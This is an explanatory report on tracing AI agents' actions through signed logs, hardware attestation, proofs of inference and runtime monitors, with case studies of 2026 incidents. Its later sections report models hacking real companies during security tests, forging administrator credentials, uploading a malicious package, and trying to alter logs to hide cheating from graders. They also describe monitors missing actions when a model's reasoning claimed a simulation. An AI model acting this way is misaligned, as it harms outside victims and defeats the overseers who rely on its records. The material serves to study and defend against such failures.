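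| Evidence family, Msebenzi | July 2026 | The tool, the outcome, and hashes of arguments and results | The operator signs its own conduct |
| Agent Action Capsule, Mih | November 2026 | One action, the checks on it, and whether its effect was confirmed | The verifier must find out who may use the key |

The format from Birkholz and colleagues gives an investigator the most detailed record. It could include the customer's complaint, the agent's reasoning, the refund call and the payment system's reply. It can also identify the program that made the recording, which helps if that program is separate from the agent.

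AIVS, which Stone presents as a self-contained bundle that anyone can check offline, has a serious flaw because its hashes leave out the inputs and outputs of each action. Each row's hash covers only the row number, session, action type, tool name, cost of running the action, time and previous hash. In the shop's log, someone could change the refund from 40 euros to 400, and every hash would still match. The signature would also remain valid, since it covers only those hashes. Stone's claim in the draft that AIVS detects the modification of any field is therefore wrong.

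The signature in AIVS is also optional. Without one, anyone can rewrite the log and recompute the chain. The bundle includes its own checking program, so a careful investigator would use a separately obtained copy instead of the bundled one.

Msebenzi's format records hashes of the arguments and results, and Mih's draft likewise commits to an action's content by hash. Mih's draft builds on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), a system for submitting signed statements to a transparency log and getting signed receipts back. The IETF has standardised this method of submitting records, but not the content of an agent's record. Slides from the SCITT working group's July session, published by the IETF (2026), list two RFCs, the IETF's finished publications: RFC 9943 for the architecture and RFC 9942 for the receipt format.

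At the same session, Mih reported on a test in which seven independent parties exchanged and checked records. One signed statement was submitted to two transparency services, one running Microsoft's software, and both receipts passed. Mih works for a company that promotes the format, but the slides point to public records of each test. Each party had devised its own way to turn a record into bytes before hashing it. One learned "the hard way" that it had to hash an identifier's raw bytes rather than its text form. *Canonical Payload Binding* (Mih and Sokolov, 2026), also an individual draft, proposes a common rule for this step.

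No IETF working group is responsible for the agent formats yet. In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session that could have led to a working group on auditing agents, but the IETF declined the request on 6 July (request history in Kühlewind, 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*). Later that month, the SCITT chairs offered their group three options: finish its current work and wind down, take on a new remit, or keep a list of outside formats that use SCITT. Competing formats are likely to continue for now, so an investigator may need different software for each company's logs.

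### Measured costs and actual use

Signed logs take little computing time or storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. An agent that took 10,000 actions a day would produce less than 2 gigabytes of these records a year, not counting any long documents it handled.

Other measurements are similar. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports about 102 microseconds to create a signature, 89 to check one and under 15 to extend the chain. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, all the checks on a request with one tool call took 174 microseconds, though many of them concern identity and permissions, not logging. That adds about 0.02% to a one-second model call. In *AuditWeave* (2026), chained recording took 93 times as long as adding plain entries to a list, but a single processor core handled about 44,600 events per second.

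These figures come from laboratory tests, some on a single laptop, and *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* did not test thousands of agents at once. But even if the overhead grew tenfold, it would still be small compared with the seconds a model usually takes to respond.

There is much less evidence of actual use. According to Figuera, commercial products for monitoring agents, such as LangSmith and Langfuse, collect their data from inside the agent's process. Bindschaedler and colleagues find that such tools rely on the operator being honest and keep records that can be edited. Both sources promote a rival design, but they agree on how the existing products work.

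Msebenzi's format has a field for the permission that preceded an action, but he acknowledges that no deployed recorder links that field to a real permission. He also notes that nobody has yet built a second, independent program that signs records in the format, so it is uncertain whether two companies' software would produce identical bytes for the same action.

The techniques are well established outside AI. Bindschaedler and colleagues model part of their design on CloudTrail, Amazon's log of activity in its cloud service, which uses hashes to link its summary files. Transparency logs have existed for website certificates since 2013. Applying these techniques to agents mostly requires agreement and engineering, not new cryptography.

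### Personal data and retention

A stolen log could do more harm than the disputed refund, because a log detailed enough to explain the refund will contain the customer's complaint and perhaps her address and payment details. Birkholz and colleagues warn that recorded tool calls may also include passwords, and that an agent's reasoning may contain guesses about someone's health or politics.

Companies may nevertheless have to keep such records for a long time. Birkholz and colleagues list minimum periods of six months for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, 12 months under the payment-card industry's security standard, and 30 months for US federal systems, including 18 months in slower storage. They recommend at least 12 months. However, European data protection law requires companies to limit the personal data they hold.

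Separating the content from the chain eases this conflict. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), an access-control system for agents, the operator can erase the encrypted content of old entries but leave their rows in place, so the chain can still be verified. An investigator could see that an entry had existed but couldn't read it. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt every event with its own key, so a shop could let an auditor read three disputed events without revealing the other 997. This protects the other events only if the auditor accepts just those three keys. A court that obtained the key for a whole batch could read everything in it.

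Hashes of short, predictable data, which has no room for a watermark, can also reveal that data. Someone who sees the hash of the refund's arguments and knows the order number and currency can work out any amount up to 1,000 euros. There are only 100,000 possibilities, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in less than a second to find the match. Msebenzi's format has this weakness because it hashes the arguments unchanged. Rampalli recommends salting, which means adding a random value before hashing. The shop would keep the random value with the encrypted content and erase both together.

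### Operators who do not want a log

An operator that expects its records to cause trouble can choose not to keep any, and no signature scheme can prevent this. It could also record only harmless sessions, or switch the recorder off before a risky one and claim that it failed. Msebenzi requires software to report a recording failure but lets the operator decide what happens next. Some operators let the action go ahead, while others withhold the result from the agent until they have a record.

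The law closes only part of this gap. The AI Act's logging rules cover high-risk systems, and an ordinary customer-support agent probably isn't one. The EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content makes logging outputs optional for providers.

Other companies have more leverage. A payment provider could refuse refund requests from any agent whose token doesn't allow for a receipt, and an insurer could make independent records a condition of cover. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) argues that regulators, courts and insurers need evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's cooperation, and proposes that someone other than the operator hold the records.

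Receipts would not automatically help the customer, however. Sello encrypts each one to the agent's owner, so if the shop both owns and operates the agent, an outsider needs the shop's key to read it. The payment provider could still disclose its own record of the refund, perhaps under a court order. The deleted folder has no such second source unless the shop arranged one in advance.

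## Attestation of the software, model and authority behind an action

Attestation can help establish which program held the signing key, whether a model produced the action, and whether anyone had allowed the agent to act. A signed log alone does not answer these questions. For the 40-euro refund, attestation could cover the software and hardware that ran, the model that wrote the call, and the person or organisation that authorised the agent to give refunds.

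The software, the model and the authority behind an action each need their own evidence, because proof of one does not establish the others. For example, an intruder could run an exact copy of a shop's software, with the right model, without the shop's permission, or a contractor with full permission could have swapped the model for a cheaper one.

### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets one computer check what another is running before trusting it. *RFC 9334*, the IETF's general description of the technique by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides the work among three roles. The attester is the machine that must provide evidence of its state, the verifier assesses that evidence, and the relying party decides what to do with the result. In one example, a bank system refuses to deal with any machine not known to be in a good state.

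If the shop's payment provider had such a rule, the check might go like this:

1. The shop's server, the attester, starts up in measured stages. Code in read-only memory hashes the next program, the bootloader, and stores the hash where the bootloader can't alter it. The bootloader hashes the operating system before starting it, and the operating system does the same for the agent's software.
2. The verifier sends the server a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
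3. Protected hardware in the server signs the hashes and the nonce with a private key that should never leave the chip.
4. The verifier checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer, which vouches that the key exists only inside genuine hardware.
5. It compares the hashes with reference values, the hashes that the software's developer has published for the approved version.
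6. It sends its verdict to the payment system, the relying party, which accepts or refuses the refund request.

The nonce prevents the shop from reusing an old statement made before someone changed the software. But it shows only that the hardware signed the statement after the verifier sent the nonce, not when the machine took its measurements. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge in the RFC that the machine's state could also change immediately afterwards.

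A system that passes attestation still needs permission to act. The RFC gives the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. Likewise, the payment provider would need to know that the attested server was acting for this shop.

### Binding a model to the refund call

Software can hash a model's weights just as it hashes a program. If the model runs inside protected hardware, the measured software can hash the weights as it loads them, create a new signing key pair, and include both the hash and the public key in the signed evidence. It then uses the private key to sign every tool call the model writes.

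By checking the signature on the refund call, an investigator can trace the call to the software that held the key, the weights it loaded, and the chip that attested to both. Unlike an ordinary signed log, this could also rule out that an employee typed the refund by hand, but only if the software signs nothing except the model's output. Someone has to have read the software's code to confirm that.

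A verifier also has to know which named model the hash belongs to. Anyone can download an open model and compute its hash. For a closed model such as Claude, the provider would have to publish the hash, and outsiders would have to trust the provider that it belongs to the model sold under that name. A published hash would at least expose a later switch to a different model.

Birkholz and colleagues designed their log format for agent conversations so that the records can be included in RFC 9334 evidence, which would connect a record of the refund with the software that made it.

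All of these checks can pass even if the refund was wrong. A prompt injection in the customer's message could make the approved model, running on untouched software, write the call that the attacker wanted. The checks would also pass if the customer had lied about the delivery charge.

### Protected hardware on GPUs

Users have reason to doubt which model they are getting. A request for a named model may pass through several resellers. *One Token Is Enough (2026)* cites an earlier test in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that were statistically incompatible with the original weights. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, report that the tool-calling behaviour of some companies' Kimi K2 services was only 61% to 72% similar to that of a reference version.

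Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to extend to those chips. In Nvidia's version, a processor with its own protected memory starts the GPU in a confidential mode, and the two encrypt the traffic between them. According to *Confidential LLM Inference (2025)*, the H100 generation did not encrypt the GPU's memory or the links between GPUs, and the later B100 added encryption for both.

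Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown from confidential computing on eight B200 chips with models of up to 397 billion parameters. A well-configured system lost about 1% to 3% of its throughput, while standard software lost 30% to 40% in some configurations. The difference comes mostly from a delay of about 12 microseconds that confidential mode adds to each instruction the main processor sends to the GPU. In a synthetic test with about 181 instructions per step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long. Bundling the instructions into one reduced the slowdown to 4%.

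Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which, judging by its name, may benefit from a low figure. They also assumed the hardware was secure and didn't measure how long attestation itself takes.

An older chip did worse in tests by three Mozilla employees, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. On one H100, throughput fell 15% for a 7-billion-parameter model, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, and 17% for a 30-billion-parameter one, from 994 to 820. (The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower speed.) Even the largest loss would be small for a shop that wanted evidence about a few hundred refunds a day.

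### Re-running the model

Someone with the weights can instead repeat the computation and compare the results. This needs no special hardware, but the results often differ even when the operator is honest. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so a sum can change with the order of the additions, which depends on how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a model with 235 billion parameters ran the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, although the software always took the most likely token.

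The method tolerates these small differences. The provider and the checker use the same random seed, so they should choose the same token at each position. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they didn't, there were typically only two or three plausible alternatives. The checker measures how far each mismatch lies from its own choice and averages over many tokens. With 300 tokens, it could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a version compressed to 4-bit numbers. Checking also takes less computing time than writing, because the model can process a finished text several times faster than it can generate one.

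Another approach removes the differences. *LLM-42 (2026)* describes software that generates text at normal speed, checks it with a computation that always gives the same result, and returns to the last consistent token after a mismatch.

Re-running has the same weakness as a watermark on predictable text. Many models would write the refund call the same way, so a match on its 40 tokens is weak evidence of which one did. The model's internal values are more distinctive. Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit compression from short fingerprints of those values, using only two tokens. However, a dishonest provider could write the call by hand, feed it through the right model and record genuine fingerprints, so the fingerprints can't prove that the model wrote the text it processed.

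Spot checks also can't establish whether one disputed action came from the declared model. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) calculates that 50 independent checks without a failure give 99% confidence that the agent departs from its declared model on no more than about 9% of requests. The disputed refund could be one of those requests. To check that call, the investigator needs its exact input and settings. Zhou's design has the sender sign a hash of the input so that the agent can't invent a different one later.

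### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A proof of inference lets someone check a model's computation without repeating it or having the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights. It then proves that the model with those weights produces a given output from a given prompt. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announces a prototype called FlashProve and gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money.

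Proving times have fallen quickly. In a test reported in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference (2026)*, an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on a single GPU. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the original computation and cost about 6.4 cents. A company could afford that for a 40-euro refund, but few would pay it for every chat message.

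Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including the random choice of tokens from a seed that the provider did not pick. But it works only for a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because ordinary rounding is too irregular to prove, so the provider would have to serve that version to customers. On a standard text, its most likely token matched the original model's at 86% of positions. Sable also suits only open models, because each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them completely.

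FlashProve keeps the weights hidden and has handled a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses about 16 billion for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times the normal computation. By default, each proof checks a single token, the one the model considers most likely. That would be enough for the support agent's "approve", but not for the refund call. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes proofs of whole replies that also hide the weights, and reports runs on a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

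Some systems save time by proving only part of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample (2026)* divided a run of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 into 163 chunks and proved five, two fixed and three chosen at random. If a provider had tampered with one of the 161 chunks outside the fixed two, the three random picks would include it about 2% of the time. The run allowed a context of only eight tokens, and its timings imply a total of about 13 hours, nearly all spent on the whole-number version of the model.

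| Method | Tested by | Largest model named | Cost | What the investigator has to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected GPUs | Asad and Grunseid | 397 billion parameters | 1–3% of throughput if well configured | The chip makers' word, and the machine's physical security |
| Re-running | Karvonen and colleagues | 30 billion | One extra pass through the model | Weak evidence from short, predictable outputs |
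| Proof of a whole reply | Solberg | 32 billion | 41–50 times the computation | A less exact version of the model |
| Proof of one token | Anthropic | 400.7 billion | 70–95 times the computation | No check on random sampling |
| Proof of sampled chunks | *Seal, Then Sample* | 70 billion | About 13 hours | A good chance of missing one altered chunk |

Unlike a watermark, a proof works as well for a forced output as for an essay. But it shows only what the model produces from a prompt, not what caused the payment. An employee could type the refund call by hand, and the shop could later run the model on the complaint and obtain a valid proof that it produces the same call. The proof can be tied to the payment only if the payment provider receives it, or at least a commitment to it, with the request.

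### Signed permission for an agent

The shop can authorise its agent by signing a credential that contains the agent's public key, the tools it may use, a maximum amount and an expiry date. The agent signs each request with its own private key, and the payment provider checks both signatures. If the limit is 50 euros, a prompt injection cannot obtain a refund of 400 euros but can still obtain one of 40. The credential shows that the shop had allowed refunds of that size, but it does not show that the shop wanted this one.

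An agent may pass part of its work to a sub-agent. In Zhou's scheme, every chain of permission starts with a person or organisation. An agent can't give a sub-agent broader permissions than its own, and a counter limits the length of the chain. Two agents can't combine their credentials to access something that neither may access alone.

Zhou's March 2026 design mainly adds to the agent's certificate a hash of its complete list of tools, with their versions, permissions and code. An ordinary credential stays valid when its holder gains new abilities, so an agent approved to write and test code could install a web browser and keep its access. In Zhou's design, software recomputes the hash from the current list before each use of a protected resource. If the shop's agent has gained a tool for bank transfers, the hashes differ, and the agent loses access until a person approves a new certificate.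 A new customer message doesn't affect the hash, because messages aren't part of the list.

The checks and log entry took about 0.62 milliseconds per tool call, while a typical call takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. In a demonstration, a program placed between the agent and its tools caught all five attempted attacks, including one that added a tool and one that replaced a tool.

The hash has limits, however. For a tool whose code is secret, it covers only the public description, so the tool's owner could change what the tool does without invalidating anyone's certificate. A command line is a single entry on the list, yet it can run `rm -rf build/` or almost anything else. An operator who controls the software that reports the current list can also hide a tool by submitting the old list, unless remote attestation or an independent gateway prevents this.

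### Payment and web-request schemes

Companies have begun to use narrower credentials for shopping and browsing. Under Web Bot Auth, a scheme that the internet company Cloudflare supports, an agent's operator signs each web request. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way, so a website can distinguish it from a program that copies its name. The signature identifies the company behind the agent but not the model, and it doesn't prove that a user asked for the action.

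Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses similar signatures to help merchants recognise approved shopping agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in 2025, focuses on the buyer's consent, which it records in signed "mandates". A buyer who is present signs the exact basket and price, while one who wants the agent to buy something later signs conditions in advance, such as a price limit.

A mandate of this kind would be good evidence in a dispute over a purchase. The support agent's refund goes from the shop to a customer, so a buyer's mandate wouldn't cover it. The shop would need its own credential, and nothing in these schemes would authorise deleting a folder on its server.

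### C2PA credentials for files

C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, maintains a standard for signed information about the origin of media files. A program that creates or edits a picture can attach a manifest, a record that may include the software's name, a list of edits and a statement that AI generated the picture. The program's maker or user signs the manifest, which contains a hash of the content. If someone changes the picture without updating the manifest, the hash no longer matches and verification fails.

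A signed manifest suits a file because the file can contain it. If the support agent sent the customer a corrected invoice as a PDF, the customer could check months later who had signed it, unless another program had removed the manifest. A valid signature wouldn't mean the invoice was correct.

The refund call and the deletion command leave no file that could carry a manifest. The shop could save its log as a file and attach a manifest to it, but the result would be a signed log, with the same risk of missing entries.

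### Physical attacks and leaked keys

Hardware attestation depends on keys staying inside the chip. Two attacks published in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, showed that someone with physical access to a server can extract secrets from protected hardware. *TEE Anchor (2026)* explains that the main cause is how the processors encrypt their memory, which only a hardware change can fix.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated (2026)* reports that TEE.fail exposed a key that Intel's system uses to certify attestations. It also describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that reveals the root secret behind a chip's attestation key. Anyone who holds such a secret can sign a false statement that approved software is running, and the verifier will see a valid signature from a genuine chip. As the title implies, a machine can be insecure even if it proves that it has the latest updates.

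These attacks matter less when a shop rents its server from a large cloud company, because the shop can't easily open the machine. The attestation is then still useful evidence against a dishonest shop. If the shop owns the server and keeps it on its own premises, it has both physical access and the most to hide, so an investigator should give the attestation much less weight.

One remedy is to attest to the machine's location as well. *TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres resist physical attacks better, and *Proof of Cloud (2025)* addresses how to confirm that a protected machine is in one. The RFC had already suggested that an owner might endorse only its own devices rather than trust every chip from a manufacturer. This moves some of the trust from the chip maker to the company that runs the building.

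### Stolen credentials and services that don't check

An intruder can misuse an agent's authority without breaking a chip. If the shop keeps the agent's private key in an ordinary file, the intruder can copy the key and sign refunds from anywhere until the credential expires or the shop revokes it. A key in protected hardware is harder to copy, but an intruder who controls the software that uses the key can still make the hardware sign a false request. Short expiry periods and low limits reduce the damage in both cases.

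Attestation also has no effect unless the service receiving the request requires it. If a payment provider accepts either an attested request or an ordinary password, an intruder with the password will use that. The investigator can't infer much from the missing attestation, because the shop's employees and its older software send requests without one every day. But Zhou writes that the necessary hardware is unavailable in most current deployments of language-model APIs, so a provider that required attestation today would turn away many legitimate agents.

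## Runtime monitoring and what incidents show about tracing actions

An approved agent with valid permission can still send a refund that nobody is owed. Runtime monitoring can prevent some of these mistakes by checking whether an action should proceed while the agent is working. Watermarks, signed logs and attestation instead help an investigator trace an action's source afterwards.

A monitor can work without a mark in the output, but it needs access to the agent. The shop can give its monitor the customer's complaint and every tool call before the call runs. The model's provider can check the text that passes through its servers, but it may not know what the shop's tools did with that text. The customer can't monitor the agent because she sees only the email and the 40 euros.

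### Rules, reviewing models and unusual patterns

The simplest monitor is a fixed rule in the software that carries out tool calls. For refunds, the shop could require that the money go back to the card that paid and that an employee approve anything over 50 euros. For deletions, it could allow `rm -rf` only in certain folders. Such rules take almost no time to check and always give the same result. But `rm -rf build/` would pass even if the folder held the only copy of something, because the rule checks only the folder's name.

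A classifier or a second language model can instead read the trajectory and judge whether the next action makes sense. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a classifier checks each action before it runs, unless a rule already allows it. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three refusals in a row, the software asks the user. OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode, auto-review, for tool calls that need elevated permissions.

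A reviewing model could compare the complaint with the order and detect that the shop never charged for express delivery, or that the complaint contains instructions addressed to the agent. Before the deletion, it could detect that the agent had saved a new file in the build folder ten minutes earlier. It can also get either case wrong, and each check adds the cost and delay of another model call. To save time, a company can run the same kind of check "offline", on finished trajectories, but that is too late to prevent the folder's deletion.

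Other monitors look for unusual patterns without interpreting individual actions, so they are better at catching a series of bad actions than a single one. If the support agent normally gives ten refunds a day, 300 in an hour would set off an alert, and so might five to the same card. A single dishonest claim for 40 euros would look like any other refund, and deleting a build folder is too routine to stand out.

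A company that runs the model itself can also monitor the model's internal activity, the numbers the neural network computes as it writes. The shop couldn't do this with a closed model. Anthropic already runs such monitors in production, but Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### What published tests of monitors found

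In 2026, several developers' models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic and OpenAI later used records of these incidents to check whether their monitors would have caught them.

Anthropic ran three kinds of monitor on transcripts of three incidents, each involving a different Claude model, and published the results in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The transcripts are trajectories that include the model's written reasoning. The "cyber classifiers" in the table are filters that normally stop customers from using Claude for hacking.

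| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode: actions blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor: actions flagged | About 1% | About 50% | Incident flagged, no percentage given |
| Cyber classifiers: turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |

The chance of preventing the harm depends on what a model does after a block, as well as on the share of actions blocked. In a few re-runs from the point of a block, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. At Mythos 5's block rate, three blocks in a row would come quickly and trigger a warning to the user. At a 7% rate, if blocks were independent, only about one in 2,900 sequences of three actions would be blocked entirely.

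Anthropic thinks the likely reason for the 7% is that the run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode's instructions allow. The shop would have a similar problem, because a monitor configured to treat refunds as part of the agent's job will presumably let most refunds through, including some it should stop.

The offline monitor's results depended on which parts of the transcript it could read. Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. The internal research model's reasoning helped the monitor because the model had noticed and described the harm it was causing, and the monitor flagged nothing when that reasoning was removed.

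Anthropic tested the monitors only on runs it already knew were harmful, so these figures don't show how often the monitors would raise false alarms in ordinary work. Anthropic doesn't use auto mode or the cyber classifiers in security tests because of false alarms. The classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They would have stopped the authorised exercise as well as the unauthorised break-in.

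Anthropic also searched about 481 million stored transcripts for similar incidents. A first scan selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, which involved seven runs, and nothing else as serious. Only about one in 1.3 million of the selected transcripts was part of a serious incident. A reviewer that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would have produced about 920 false alarms alongside the seven real cases.

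In its technical report on a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI estimates that its current monitor of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In preliminary tests, Codex's auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for either monitor.

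OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If an alert pages staff and they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the activity. Pausing within an hour might have been soon enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took almost 13 hours to go from running commands on one server to controlling several groups of machines. But a refund or a deletion takes about a second, so only a check before the action can stop it.

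Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has added such a check to its security tests. When a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, a classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, but it built them after the incidents and gives no detection rate.

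A correct alert can also fail to change anything. On 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, one of OpenAI's security tools detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to the right evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. Anthropic had a similar problem with its training tasks, where human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false positives.

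### How long the break-ins went unnoticed

The incidents also test whether anyone can trace an agent's actions to a model. All of them happened during security tests, usually "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information.

| Developer | Date of the break-in | How the developer learned of it | Time until it knew its model was involved |
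|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July 2026 | An alert about other activity, then a comparison of evidence with Hugging Face | 7 to 9 days |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April 2026 | A search of stored transcripts in July | About three to four months for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | A further search in August | About seven months |
| Google | May 2026 | A notice from the testing company in late July | Two to three months |
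| Meta | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

### Matching the evidence at Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. OpenAI didn't yet know that its own models were responsible.

On 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its internal research systems, separate from the Hugging Face break-in. The activity led investigators to an account on another company's storage service, where the agents had stored stolen data and software. The files OpenAI preserved from that account included login credentials for Hugging Face.

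Three matches then connected the two investigations on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials after learning that an attacker had taken them. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence.

None of this evidence was a watermark or depended on how a model had worded its output. Hugging Face knew what had happened to its systems but not who had done it, while OpenAI had records of its agents but hadn't recognised the victim. OpenAI doesn't explain how Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion.

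The matches identified OpenAI's test environment, not a particular model. Many agents there shared one login for the server that supplied their software packages, so a log entry under that login couldn't show which agent had acted. OpenAI still attributes most of the break-in to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. It reviewed stored records of the individual test runs in detail and presumably based the attribution on them.

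Login credentials alone would also have been misleading, because the agents obtained a signing key and used it to create administrator credentials. OpenAI's software accepted these as genuine, although nobody at OpenAI had authorised them.

The investigation also supports keeping records where the agent can't change them. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. It also observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool use, but none affected the copies that its graders and monitors read.

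### Three incidents found in one day

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. The review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. Anthropic had held the evidence for months but had generally checked only a sample of such transcripts.

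The first search had also missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while collecting files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Even with a complete log, investigators can miss an incident if they search only part of it.

The victims would probably not have traced the intrusions themselves. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations affected by the first incidents, and neither had noticed anything. In one incident, Opus 4.7 obtained a database with several hundred rows of real data. It also found accounts on the victim's system with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left. "CTF" stands for "capture the flag", so the victim might have guessed that the intruder was taking part in an exercise, but couldn't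 have identified a model or company from the name.

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's own security systems removed it in less than an hour, but by then 15 systems had installed and run it. Removing the package limited the damage, while the connection to Claude came from Anthropic's transcripts. Anthropic has since given PyPI technical details that PyPI can compare with its own records.

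The transcripts showed which model had acted and what it had done, but it was harder to establish why. In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had believed they were in a simulation, largely because their written reasoning contained that claim. It withdrew the conclusion in September, after researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs added that the systems were real. The model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Likewise, if the support agent's log contains the sentence "the customer is owed 40 euros", that doesn't prove why the agent sent the money.

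The models' authority was also unclear, because the instructions told them to find the hidden information but didn't specify which systems they were allowed to enter. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed the company was part of the exercise. A signed transcript could not have shown which systems were off limits, because nobody had set those limits. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to state the permitted targets in the instructions and to give the same limits to a live monitor.

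Outsiders still have to trust that Anthropic searched everything and described it accurately. Its agreement with METR reduces this problem by letting METR examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. OpenAI similarly allowed METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to assess its models' behaviour independently.

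### What Google and Meta disclosed

Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May during a test that the security firm Irregular was running. Irregular had given its fictional target the same name as a real company, and the test environment had internet access by mistake. In one case Gemini guessed passwords until one worked, and in the other two it used credentials it had found in a public repository.

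An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that the firm had notified all the relevant AI companies in late July. Anthropic had told Irregular on 27 July about three incidents of its own. Irregular writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it identified the break-ins through its own review. The dates suggest that the disclosures by Hugging Face and OpenAI prompted much of this searching, and that Google might otherwise have learned of its case much later.

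Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), the company had felt that the incidents did not require public disclosure, but it made sure the three victims knew about them.

Google doesn't specify which records connected the break-ins to Gemini, either in the statements quoted by Sabin or in Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). It does say that Gemini believed the websites were part of the test and stopped once it determined that they belonged to real companies. That account presumably comes from transcripts, but outsiders can't check it without them. It warrants caution because Anthropic's first account of its models' beliefs in the Claude incidents didn't hold up.

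Meta disclosed less. It confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error. A second Reuters report, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, cites The Information for the model's name and the claim that the model changed the victim's internal systems. Huo's NPR report, *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026), called Meta's statement brief and vague.

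The August coverage does not include how Meta noticed the break-in, what evidence linked its model to it, or how long the discovery took. Meta may have received the same notice from Irregular that Google did. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

### Attacks through open models and resold access

In all these cases, the company running the model had a reason to find out what had happened and was willing to tell the victim, which is not true of a criminal. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that combine automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, a trade-press account of the warning, adds that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent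 than before, but not new in kind.

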